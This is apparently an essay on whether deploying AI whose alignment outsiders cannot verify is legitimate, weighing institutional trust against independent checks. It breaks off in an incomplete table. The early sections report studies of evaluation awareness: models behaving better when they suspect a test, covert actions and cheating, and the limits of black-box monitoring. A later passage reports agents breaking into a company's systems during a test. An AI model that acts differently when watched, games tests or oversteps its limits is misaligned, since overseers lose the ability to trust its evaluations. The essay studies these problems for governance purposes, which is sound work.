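# Public legitimacy of deploying powerful AI whose alignment outsiders cannot check

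## What outsiders cannot check, and what makes power legitimate

AI developers now release systems that can do serious harm if they go wrong, and the company that built a system holds most of the evidence on whether it will go wrong. Political philosophers and writers on AI governance therefore ask what would entitle a developer to put such a system into general use in a democracy, and in particular whether the public can reasonably accept it on trust.

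Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI system that does what it should. Millions of people use it, and hospitals, banks and government offices rely on it for decisions about people who never chose to use it. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the system is safe. The company says it is, the regulator sees no reason to disagree, and both happen to be right. Since the system does no harm, any objection to this arrangement has to concern the position of the people who live with it. They cannot tell this system from a dangerous one that has so far given no sign of danger.

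An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims people intend it to pursue, including when nobody is watching. A system can be very good at its work and still be misaligned, because it takes forbidden shortcuts or pursues something its makers never wanted. Outsiders are people without access to a developer's models, training data and staff, including citizens, journalists, most scientists and, often, regulators. Verifying alignment means establishing it with evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. The imagined system is aligned, but no outsider has verified that it is.

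### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

Developers test their models for alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring of models during training and in use, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately looks for failures. Each method samples only some of a model's behavior. But calling a system aligned is a claim about how it will behave in every situation it meets, including those nobody has thought of, and no developer can test all of them in advance.

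A language model may behave differently in tests than in use if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Without this possibility, relying on a sample of tests would not be much of a problem. Crash-test laboratories also work from samples, and they can generalise because a car crumples the same way whether or not engineers are watching.

Language models' ability to distinguish tests from real use is well documented. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The experiment does not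 show whether a model would ask itself, unprompted, if it is being tested and act on the answer.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar moments of real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the details. The test checked whether an agent (a model carrying out a long task with software tools) respected warnings it came across as it worked. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

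Success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. When it worked out that the point was to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it had to resist malicious instructions planted in its materials, which would make a warning look like something to ignore, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling an agent it was in a test changed little, but telling it the right purpose made success much more likely, and telling it the wrong one made success much less likely. The sample was small, with six models from one company, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

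So that study did not bear out the usual fear that a model behaves well for the examiner and badly afterwards, but the fear has some support elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run jointly with OpenAI, on the model o3. When the experimenters removed remarks about testing from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the task measured agent behaviour. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor barely changed (57% to 53%). That experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated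 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test made little difference to what they did.

These results come from different models and tasks and need not contradict one another, but they mean that nobody has a standard correction to apply. A good test result is evidence of alignment to the extent that a misaligned system would have done worse. With evaluation awareness, a misaligned system might do just as well, and an aligned one might do badly because it misread the test.

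### What citizens, regulators and developers each cannot check

Citizens know the least about AI systems, and legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes two obstacles to their knowing more. Proprietary opacity is a company's withholding of model internals, data and prompts as trade secrets. Complexity opacity is the difficulty that laypeople, and often experts, have in following the kind of statistical inference these systems use. Full publication would remove only the first obstacle. People can judge a system by their own use of it, but that gives them a tiny sample of everyday tasks, not the rare situations in which a misaligned system would do damage. For everything else they depend on reports, which can originate with the developer. For example, what newspaper readers know about evaluation awareness in OpenAI's models originally came from OpenAI.

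Regulators can employ people who understand the evidence, but they have trouble getting access to it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify serious safety claims through black-box testing, in which the tester sends a model prompts and reads its responses. Its best example comes from Anthropic's work on a model named Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal states found signs of such awareness 6.5% of the time. An outside tester who saw only the text would have missed most of it. Apollo does evaluations of this kind and would gain from the access it asks for, but it has also withheld reassurance when it could have offered it. Ivanov, citing Anthropic's own documentation in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, relates that Apollo received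 early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. Some outsiders now get more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, with limits on what they may publish, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Even developers, who have the model, the training data and the staff, cannot be sure that a model is aligned. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that, during limited internal use, produced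 failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. For its model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the internal readouts linked awareness of a test to some choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

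A company may have built an aligned system without knowing it, in which case even an honest assurance is only its best estimate. The developer's uncertainty also limits what access can achieve, because a regulator that sees everything the developer sees would share that uncertainty.

### Trust and trustworthiness

When people cannot verify someone's conduct, they may still trust that person, which means accepting dependence on someone they cannot check or control. Some trust is needed even where checks exist. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) points out that people with guarantees or proofs have no need of trust, but that guarantees are always incomplete. Auditors check the accounts, for example, but someone has to trust the auditors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, monitoring can also reduce trust, since past a certain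 threshold, the more one watches and constrains a person, the less one trusts them.

Trustworthy people and institutions are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts them. Trust is an attitude, which people can hold towards someone untrustworthy or withhold from someone trustworthy. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each. Investors, including supposedly canny professionals, trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost the money. Some parents in Germany and Britain mistrusted the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and left their children open to measles because they wrongly thought the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease.

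The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. Public trust in a developer whose AI is aligned could be well-grounded even if the public had no good evidence for it. But the AI's alignment doesn't guarantee that the trust is well-grounded, since a careless company can produce an aligned system by luck.

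O'Neill thinks there is a fundamental reason why good evidence of trustworthiness is hard to find. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a false promise fails at once if anyone can see through it. A developer's reassuring manner is therefore weak evidence that the public can trust it. The number of its users is weak evidence too. O'Neill observes that when people cannot opt out, their going along is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. For example, a patient whose hospital uses an AI system to read scans has not meaningfully placed trust in the company that made it.

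### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy is a standard for judging power, and AI systems already exercise some. Abiri mentions ranking speech, filtering applicants and sorting claims. Whoever sets a system's aims decides such matters for people they will never meet. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) asks of any such arrangement why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should.

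Power has descriptive legitimacy when people believe that those who hold it exercise it rightfully, and normative legitimacy when they do exercise it rightfully, whatever people believe. The descriptive sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that every system of authority rests on belief, whether in tradition, in the rulers themselves or in the legality of their rule. Philosophers who use the normative sense ask what justifies power, as John Rawls did about the state's coercive power. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement.

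In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled have shown consent by some recognised act, such as voting. Abiri cites him for the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief, but the book attacks that view and calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argued that the British electoral system, for example, was losing legitimacy because its results had drifted away from what the British believe elections are for, and that this happened before people publicly acknowledged it. A survey of whether people thought the system legitimate would have measured the wrong thing. Beetham judges power by a society's own standards, though, and leaves it to philosophers to ask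 whether those standards are right.

An arrangement can have descriptive legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose a benefits agency hands its decisions to an AI system without the parliamentary vote that the law requires, and conceals this. Claimants like the quick answers and assume the arrangement is proper, so it has descriptive legitimacy but, on most accounts, no normative legitimacy. In a neighbouring country, parliament approves the same system after open debate and gives claimants a right of appeal, but a false rumour of bribery convinces most of them that the arrangement is a fraud. It then has normative legitimacy but not descriptive legitimacy. Neither example establishes whether the system is aligned, meaning that it faithfully pursues its intended aims.

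Alignment, then, does not guarantee legitimacy in either sense. Abiri argues this for legitimacy as public belief, writing that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. His evidence is social media, which gave people far more access to an audience, yet the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should set the rules. The parallel is loose because people dispute whether platforms, though useful, pursued the aims their users would have wanted. The platforms' history shows that a useful system can lack acceptance, but it does not test whether a truly aligned one can.

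### Four answers

One answer to the opening question is that the public may rely on competent developers and regulators, as it relies on other experts whose work it cannot check. A second is that there must be a check that does not depend on the developer. This fits the philosopher Seth Lazar's requirement that competent members of a community be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately. A third is that the public or its representatives must authorise a developer to use the power, even if the AI is safe. The last is that a record of safe use can earn the public acceptance that no assurance could earn beforehand.

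People who hold these views disagree about values and also about questions that evidence can inform: whether laypeople can recognise trustworthy institutions, what a clean record shows, whether trust survives failure, and whether anyone can check alignment on the public's behalf.

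## The case for relying on competent institutions

People who think the public may rely on competent developers and regulators can start by pointing out how little anyone checks of what they believe. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of beliefs he held without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes long training to understand.

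Hardwig argued that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it cannot check the evidence. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a drug works. Her neighbour has none and could not follow hers, but he has good reason to think she has done the necessary research. On Hardwig's view, the neighbour is justified in believing the drug works. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. A rational layperson will therefore usually defer to the experts. He may raise objections, but only trained people can judge whether they are good.

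Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors on an experiment with short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent as long on the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none could have done the theoretical work that the results might call for. If physicists may rely on results they cannot check, it seems odd to demand more of a citizen who uses an AI system.

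But Hardwig thought a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. When experts disagree, he thought laypeople should suspend belief or admit that they are choosing on some basis other than reason. He also held that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

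### How laypeople can judge experts

Hardwig left open how the neighbour can tell a real researcher from a fraud. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) addressed that problem for cases where two apparent experts contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

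Laypeople can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because much of it rests on claims they cannot assess. But if they watch a debate in which one side answers every objection and the other never does, they have some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warned against relying on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they all got their opinion from the same place. Goldman showed this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert would call a system safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were not. Her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a listener who began at 50% should move to 75%. When a second expert agrees with her, the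 listener multiplies that ratio by another one:

P(second agrees | first says safe, system is safe) ÷ P(second agrees | first says safe, system is not safe)

If the second expert is as good as the first and works independently, this ratio is also 3, and the listener should move to 90%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 75%. The ratio is also 1 if he agrees with her only 80% of the time, as long as he agrees as often when she is wrong as when she is right. So a hundred experts who all follow one leader add nothing to the leader's opinion. A second expert can add something by doing his own tests or by checking the first expert's reasoning for mistakes she missed.

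Credentials have a similar weakness, since Goldman treated them as a form of agreement in which established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the field's accepted methods. On interests, he cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is bias, because companies may sponsor studies mainly of drugs they already expect to do well, but the gap is still a good reason to ask who paid for a study.

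Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today could only guess whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to look up and check the astronomers' prediction. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can tell that the mechanic's repair worked. Experts who are right often enough about such things demonstrate their expertise to people who lack it, and can then vouch for other experts. Goldman still called his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed", since laypeople often cannot find out an expert's record when they need it.

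The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that a policy can be democratically legitimate even if citizens cannot assess the science behind it, as long as they can reliably tell what trustworthy experts agree on. They can judge expertise by whether someone is trained in the field, does research in it and is respected by others who do. Signs of dishonesty include a conflict of interest, faked data or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Responsible experts submit to peer review, share their data and answer objections. In her view, citizens should accept a consensus of trustworthy experts, which they can look up in surveys of the field or reports by scientific academies, and suspend judgement until there is one.

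Anderson tested these criteria on global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply them. Yet surveys in the United States showed a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so many people either had not applied the criteria or had not believed the result. She blamed this partly on the culture of political debate and hoped that democratic reforms would help. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues, however, that when experts conflict, laypeople cannot reliably improve their beliefs by assessing the experts. That objection matters less where there is a consensus, as on global warming, than where experts still disagree.

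### Medicines and aircraft

People place this kind of trust in medicines and aircraft every day. A patient who takes a new tablet has not read the trials and could not interpret them, but the manufacturer had to test the drug on people, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment, and a regulator examined the results before allowing the sale. Doctors continue to report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw the drug. Passengers board an aircraft without knowing how its control software works, because a regulator has certified the design and other people would find out if such aircraft kept crashing.

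The patient and the passenger have the sort of evidence that Goldman described. They know roughly how often planes crash, and they can see that the people who certify planes do not earn a living by selling them. Trust can be misplaced when that separation weakens. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Most passengers did not know this when they boarded, but the crashes were impossible to hide, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

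Aircraft regulators certify planes without promising that they will never crash, and medicines regulators approve drugs that they know will harm some patients, because both judge the risk acceptable given the benefit. Defenders of institutional trust can similarly argue that competent people have looked for the dangers of an AI system and would act if they found any, without claiming that a regulator can prove the system aligned.

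### An agency with powers, or companies that police themselves

The European Union has given a public agency the job of checking AI developers. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, unlike a drug company, which needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, an AI developer can release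 a model without the Commission's approval.

Europeans under this system do not have to rely entirely on the developer's honesty, since a company that hides information risks a fine. But they do have to trust the Commission to have enough skilled staff, use its powers against very large companies, stay independent of the industry, and notice problems in time. A dangerous model could be in wide use before anyone at the Commission had examined it.

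The United States has relied more on the developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee at each company would oversee these steps and receive the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

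The accord is voluntary and created no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". He also described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. The four promises do not include publishing what the auditors find.

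The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting with officials in December 2026, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. These deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but are less useful for judging whether a company has chosen a demanding auditor or set itself easy standards.

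Letting AI developers regulate themselves is reasonable in some ways. They know their systems better than any official does, they can react within hours, and a disaster would lose them customers and expose them to lawsuits. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. But under the accord, citizens have to take nearly everything on trust, including that the company will look hard for faults, choose an auditor who might embarrass it, and hold back a profitable product if the auditor finds something. A company would keep most of the profit from releasing first but bear only part of the cost of a disaster.

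### Applying the tests to AI

How well citizens could judge either arrangement depends on whether the evidence that Goldman and Anderson describe exists for AI, and some of it does. Developers and their critics argue in public, and a reader with no technical training can notice when a company leaves an objection unanswered. For instance, anyone could look for Anthropic's reply to cheema's objection about evaluation awareness. But the argument soon depends on evidence that only the company has, and a critic who falls silent at that point may lack access rather than good objections. Developers also keep much of their data secret, which makes Anderson's criterion of sharing data hard for them to meet.

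Leading AI researchers disagree on the largest question, whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that it could, while Yann LeCun has dismissed the idea. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI, so credentials cannot settle their dispute. They also did not win it for telling whether a finished system is aligned, a skill for which there is no established qualification.

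Hardwig and Anderson would both advise a layperson to suspend judgement here. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but it does not settle whether to release a system. If developers release one while the public withholds judgement, the public still lives with the consequences.

Defenders can answer that experts disagree about future AI, and might well agree that a particular model is safe to use today. That is plausible, but Goldman's point about independence applies here. If academics, journalists and officials have all read the same safety report by the developer, and would have accepted it whether or not it was right, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the report. The Commission's power to test a model itself could therefore be very useful to citizens, if the Commission uses it. An auditor under the accord could also help, if the company gives it enough access to find what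 the company missed.

Evidence about experts' interests is easy to find and mostly discouraging. The people who know most about a model have worked with its training data and internals, and the developer pays most of them, often partly in shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Hardwig's exception for interested experts therefore covers many of the people a citizen would most want to consult, as well as any external auditors who depend on developers for their next contract. Interested experts can still be right, and they sometimes say things that go against their interests. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that one of its models had failed in ways its tests had missed. It had little to gain by inventing this, so the admission is more credible than a reassurance would have been. Independent critics can have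 interests too, since some sell evaluations or raise money by stressing the risks.

Track records, Goldman's best evidence, are short. The Commission only acquired its powers over these models in August 2026, and the accord is newer still. Developers have longer records, but these cover earlier, weaker models and include failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mascellino mentions earlier incidents involving the accord's signatories. Outsiders can see such failures when they become public, but they have no comparable way to confirm a developer's successes. No event shows everyone that a model is aligned, in the way that an eclipse shows everyone that the prediction of it was correct.

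Hardwig's condition is that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. The citizen relies on the regulator, and the regulator relies partly on the developer, but even the developer cannot be sure that its system is aligned. This difficulty does not undermine the more modest claim that competent people have looked for dangers and would act on what they found. That claim would justify using a system whose worst likely failures are small. But if a system could do enormous harm, the citizen would also want to know how likely the search was to find a hidden fault, and experts cannot currently say.

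### How new agencies have earned trust

A defender of institutions can fairly object that every agency once had no record, and that none could have built one if citizens had refused to rely on new regulators. In 1937, for example, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a job it had never done before by requiring manufacturers to show the agency that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

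The FDA later proved itself in the way Goldman describes. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Few laypeople could tell at the time whether she was being careful or obstructive. Then doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, and anyone could see that her doubts were justified.

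But the FDA had some advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It could keep a drug off the market until it was satisfied, whereas the Commission has to catch up with models already on sale. Doctors could count the deaths and birth defects and trace them to a particular product. University and hospital scientists could run their own tests, and a drug can't detect that it is being tested, whereas an AI model may do so and behave better as a result. Above all, the mistakes that drug regulators learned from were terrible but limited, so there was time to change the rules before the next one, and an AI regulator can't be sure that its early mistakes will be limited too.

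Legal powers and long experience are not enough to make an institution reliable. Japan's nuclear regulator had both but still came to serve the industry it oversaw. In France, by contrast, many people trusted their nuclear experts.

A new AI agency could start to build a record without waiting for a disaster. It could publish forecasts of which faults will turn up in a newly released model, how often they will occur and how serious they will be. Citizens could see whether the agency was usually right by comparing its forecasts with what happens over the following year, without needing to understand its tests. They could also compare its forecasts with the developer's. A good score would show skill at predicting common faults, but it would be weaker evidence that the agency could recognise a system that was hiding a rare and dangerous fault.

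## The case for requiring a check that does not depend on the developer

People who want an independent check on AI accept Hardwig's point that citizens must rely on experts for most of what they believe. But they think it is reasonable to trust a developer only if someone independent could discover that the trust was misplaced. Similarly, a tenant who cannot test a gas boiler may still have good reason to think it is safe if an engineer who does not work for the landlord is free to inspect it. Even before the engineer arrives, the tenant has more reason to believe the landlord, because a false assurance could be discovered.

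That person needs enough access and skill to find a fault, and the freedom to report it. An engineer who is allowed to look at the outside of the boiler but not open it would probably report no fault even if there was one, so his clean report should not reassure anybody.

### From power to publicity

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives a requirement of this kind from democratic theory. He starts from the claim that organisations use AI to govern, meaning that they use it to set, apply and enforce the norms on which an institution runs. Government agencies do this when software helps decide who gets welfare, and social media companies do it when software decides which posts to remove. AI also concentrates this power. American courts use COMPAS, a program owned by the company Northpointe, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Northpointe's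 chief executive could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, influencing decisions across these jurisdictions took legislation or a court ruling.

In Lazar's view, good results are not enough to justify such power. People with power over others may wrongly interfere with them, do not relate to them as equals, and decide matters that a self-governing community should decide together. He therefore asks whether they use the power for good ends, whether they use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy), and whether they have the right to use it at all (proper authority). Procedural legitimacy requires limits on power, clear rules that apply to everyone alike, and ways to challenge decisions and replace the people who make them. Proper authority comes from democratic authorisation. A wise and kind dictator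 might use power for good ends but would still lack procedural legitimacy and proper authority.

The next step is the publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. One practical reason is that people cannot hold officials to rules without knowing whether the officials are breaking them. Lazar also thinks secrecy can prevent authority from existing. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of the result. The next day one of them orders a resident to pick up litter she did not drop. He really is a constable but cannot prove it, so his order gives her no more reason to obey than a stranger's would.

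To judge whether power is legitimate, citizens need to know who makes decisions and how, so the powerful must be able to explain themselves. They owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the people each decision affects. Suppose an official correctly rejects a benefit claim but has no authority to decide it. The claimant may have no valid complaint about the result, but everyone with a say in who governs has a complaint about the official. Lazar concludes that the powerful don't have to explain every decision, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could get an explanation of how the system as a whole decides.

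His boldest claim is that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals, because social relations depend partly on how people understand them. If he is right, deploying an AI system that outsiders cannot verify wrongs the public even if the system is safe. Even if he is wrong, and a hidden procedure can treat people equally without their knowing it, those people lack a protection because they could not tell if their treatment changed.

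Lazar argues that consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative, and that users cannot consent on behalf of others who bear some of the burden. Both points weaken a developer's defense that its users agreed to the terms of service. The second is especially strong for a dangerous AI system, which could harm people who have never used it.

### Applying the argument to a general-purpose model

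Lazar's first premise only partly fits a general-purpose model. Such a model governs when a benefits office uses it to decide claims, but not when a programmer uses it to write code. Yet a misaligned model could do serious harm in either job, for example by breaking into other computers while writing code. The premise therefore needs to cover the power to expose people to serious danger as well as the power to govern. This goes further than Lazar does but fits his reasons, because he counts even the risk of wrongful interference as a loss of freedom.

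The demand for legitimacy and authority needs no such change. Lazar wants a record that traces each decision to someone with the authority to make it, and from that person back to the public. A misaligned model would break that chain by acting on aims nobody had authorised.

The premise that most needs amending is that citizens can judge a system without a technical explanation of the model inside it. The premise holds for one of Lazar's examples, Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. It calculated debts as if people had earned their income evenly over time, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could seem to have claimed too much. Anyone can see what is wrong with that rule without knowing how the software worked.

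Jurors deliberate in secret and nobody can inspect their minds, but the public knows how courts choose them, what evidence they may hear and how a convicted person can appeal. Lazar thinks that AI systems could meet a similar standard. A developer can publish the principles it wants a model to follow and name the people who approved them. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish such principles for its model Claude, but added that it remains unclear how Claude applies them. Citizens need to know this when a model's alignment is in doubt. A model's faults can also spread much further than a jury's, because the same model may serve millions of people.

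Lazar asks for some evidence that bears on alignment. He wants explanations to show whether a small change in the input would have reversed a decision, and whether the system decided for the right reasons. But nobody can yet show this for everything a general-purpose model might do. If publicity required citizens to determine that a model is aligned, no developer could currently meet that requirement. Lazar might accept that result, since he says that if a community cannot determine whether power over it is legitimate, "then you already have your answer." But he also holds that legitimacy comes in degrees, which leaves room for a more modest requirement.

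Citizens could instead ask about the search for misalignment. They would need to know who carried it out, what the searchers could examine, how often their methods find deliberately planted faults, and what happens when they find a real one. A reasonably competent citizen could understand the answers. They would help her judge whether anyone would have noticed if the model were misaligned, though they would not prove that it is aligned.

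Defenders of institutional trust may object that patients take medicines whose workings nobody understands. Lazar thinks this is reasonable when trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A trial can show how often an AI system reads scans correctly, but the system might conceal a rare fault during the trial, and a developer racing a rival does not fully share the public's interests.

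### Why publishing more is not enough

Onora O'Neill gives reasons for caution about the idea that developers should publish as much as possible. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the usual aim of increasing trust: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". A campaign that made the public trust every AI developer would fail by this standard if some of them did not deserve it.

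In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill observed that trust in British institutions seemed to have fallen just as they were becoming more open. The timing alone is weak evidence that openness reduced trust, and she doubted that polls measure trust well. But she also described several ways openness can do harm. People who receive a lot of unsorted information may be unable to tell what is true. People who know that everything they write will become public may be less truthful, as when head teachers write references too bland to be useful to employers. An AI engineer who expected newspapers to publish her private doubts about a model might similarly stop writing them down.

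Published targets can distort the work they are supposed to measure. In O'Neill's example, hospitals under pressure to shorten waiting lists had reason to favor the procedures that shortened them fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more. If the public judged a developer by its published safety scores, the developer would have a similar reason to train its models to score well.

O'Neill thought that deception was the real enemy of trust, and that secrecy does not always involve deception. She thought information was useful if people could trace a claim to its source and check whether that source was reliable. She wanted professionals to account for their work to independent judges with the time and experience to assess it. In her later lecture on auditing, she added that accountability should give non-experts evidence they can use. An excellent audit of an AI system might make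 its developer more careful, but it would not help outsiders decide whether to trust the system if they could not understand the findings.

### A second look

Abiri adds a principle of contestation, which gives people "a credible second look" at decisions they dispute. They need an easy way to challenge a decision, an impartial body to reconsider it, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds. Deadlines should be short, and silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers must have a guaranteed right to the information they need, including material about the model itself, and the company must not choose which cases they hear.

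Without these powers, a review can end up being only for show. Abiri gives the example of the Oversight Board that Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up to review its decisions about what people may post. The board has made the company more transparent, but it depends on Meta, which can limit its independence and its access to data.

Appeals work best for mistakes that somebody notices. Someone who is refused a bank loan knows about the refusal and can dispute it. Nobody knows to appeal against a hidden fault before it causes trouble, and an appeal after a disaster comes too late to prevent it. Appeals would do more about misalignment if they also covered developers' safety claims. Outside scientists could then make an impartial body re-examine a claim before the model is widely used.

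### A model of trusting and checking

Checking takes time and money, so people may be tempted to leave it to others. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study the consequences. In its model, users and developers interact over several rounds. Developers offer either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users can follow any of five strategies, and trust means choosing to check less often.

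The table shows the average payoff per round over ten rounds, calculated from the model's formulas with one set of its illustrative numbers. A user gains 4 points from a safe system, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and loses 0.1 for each check. A developer gains 4 when a user adopts its system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses 0.1 as a penalty if a user adopts an unsafe one. The last two kinds of user check every time until they have seen three safe or three unsafe rounds in a row, and then check a quarter of the time.

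| User's strategy | Safe system: user | Safe system: developer | Unsafe system: user | Unsafe system: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
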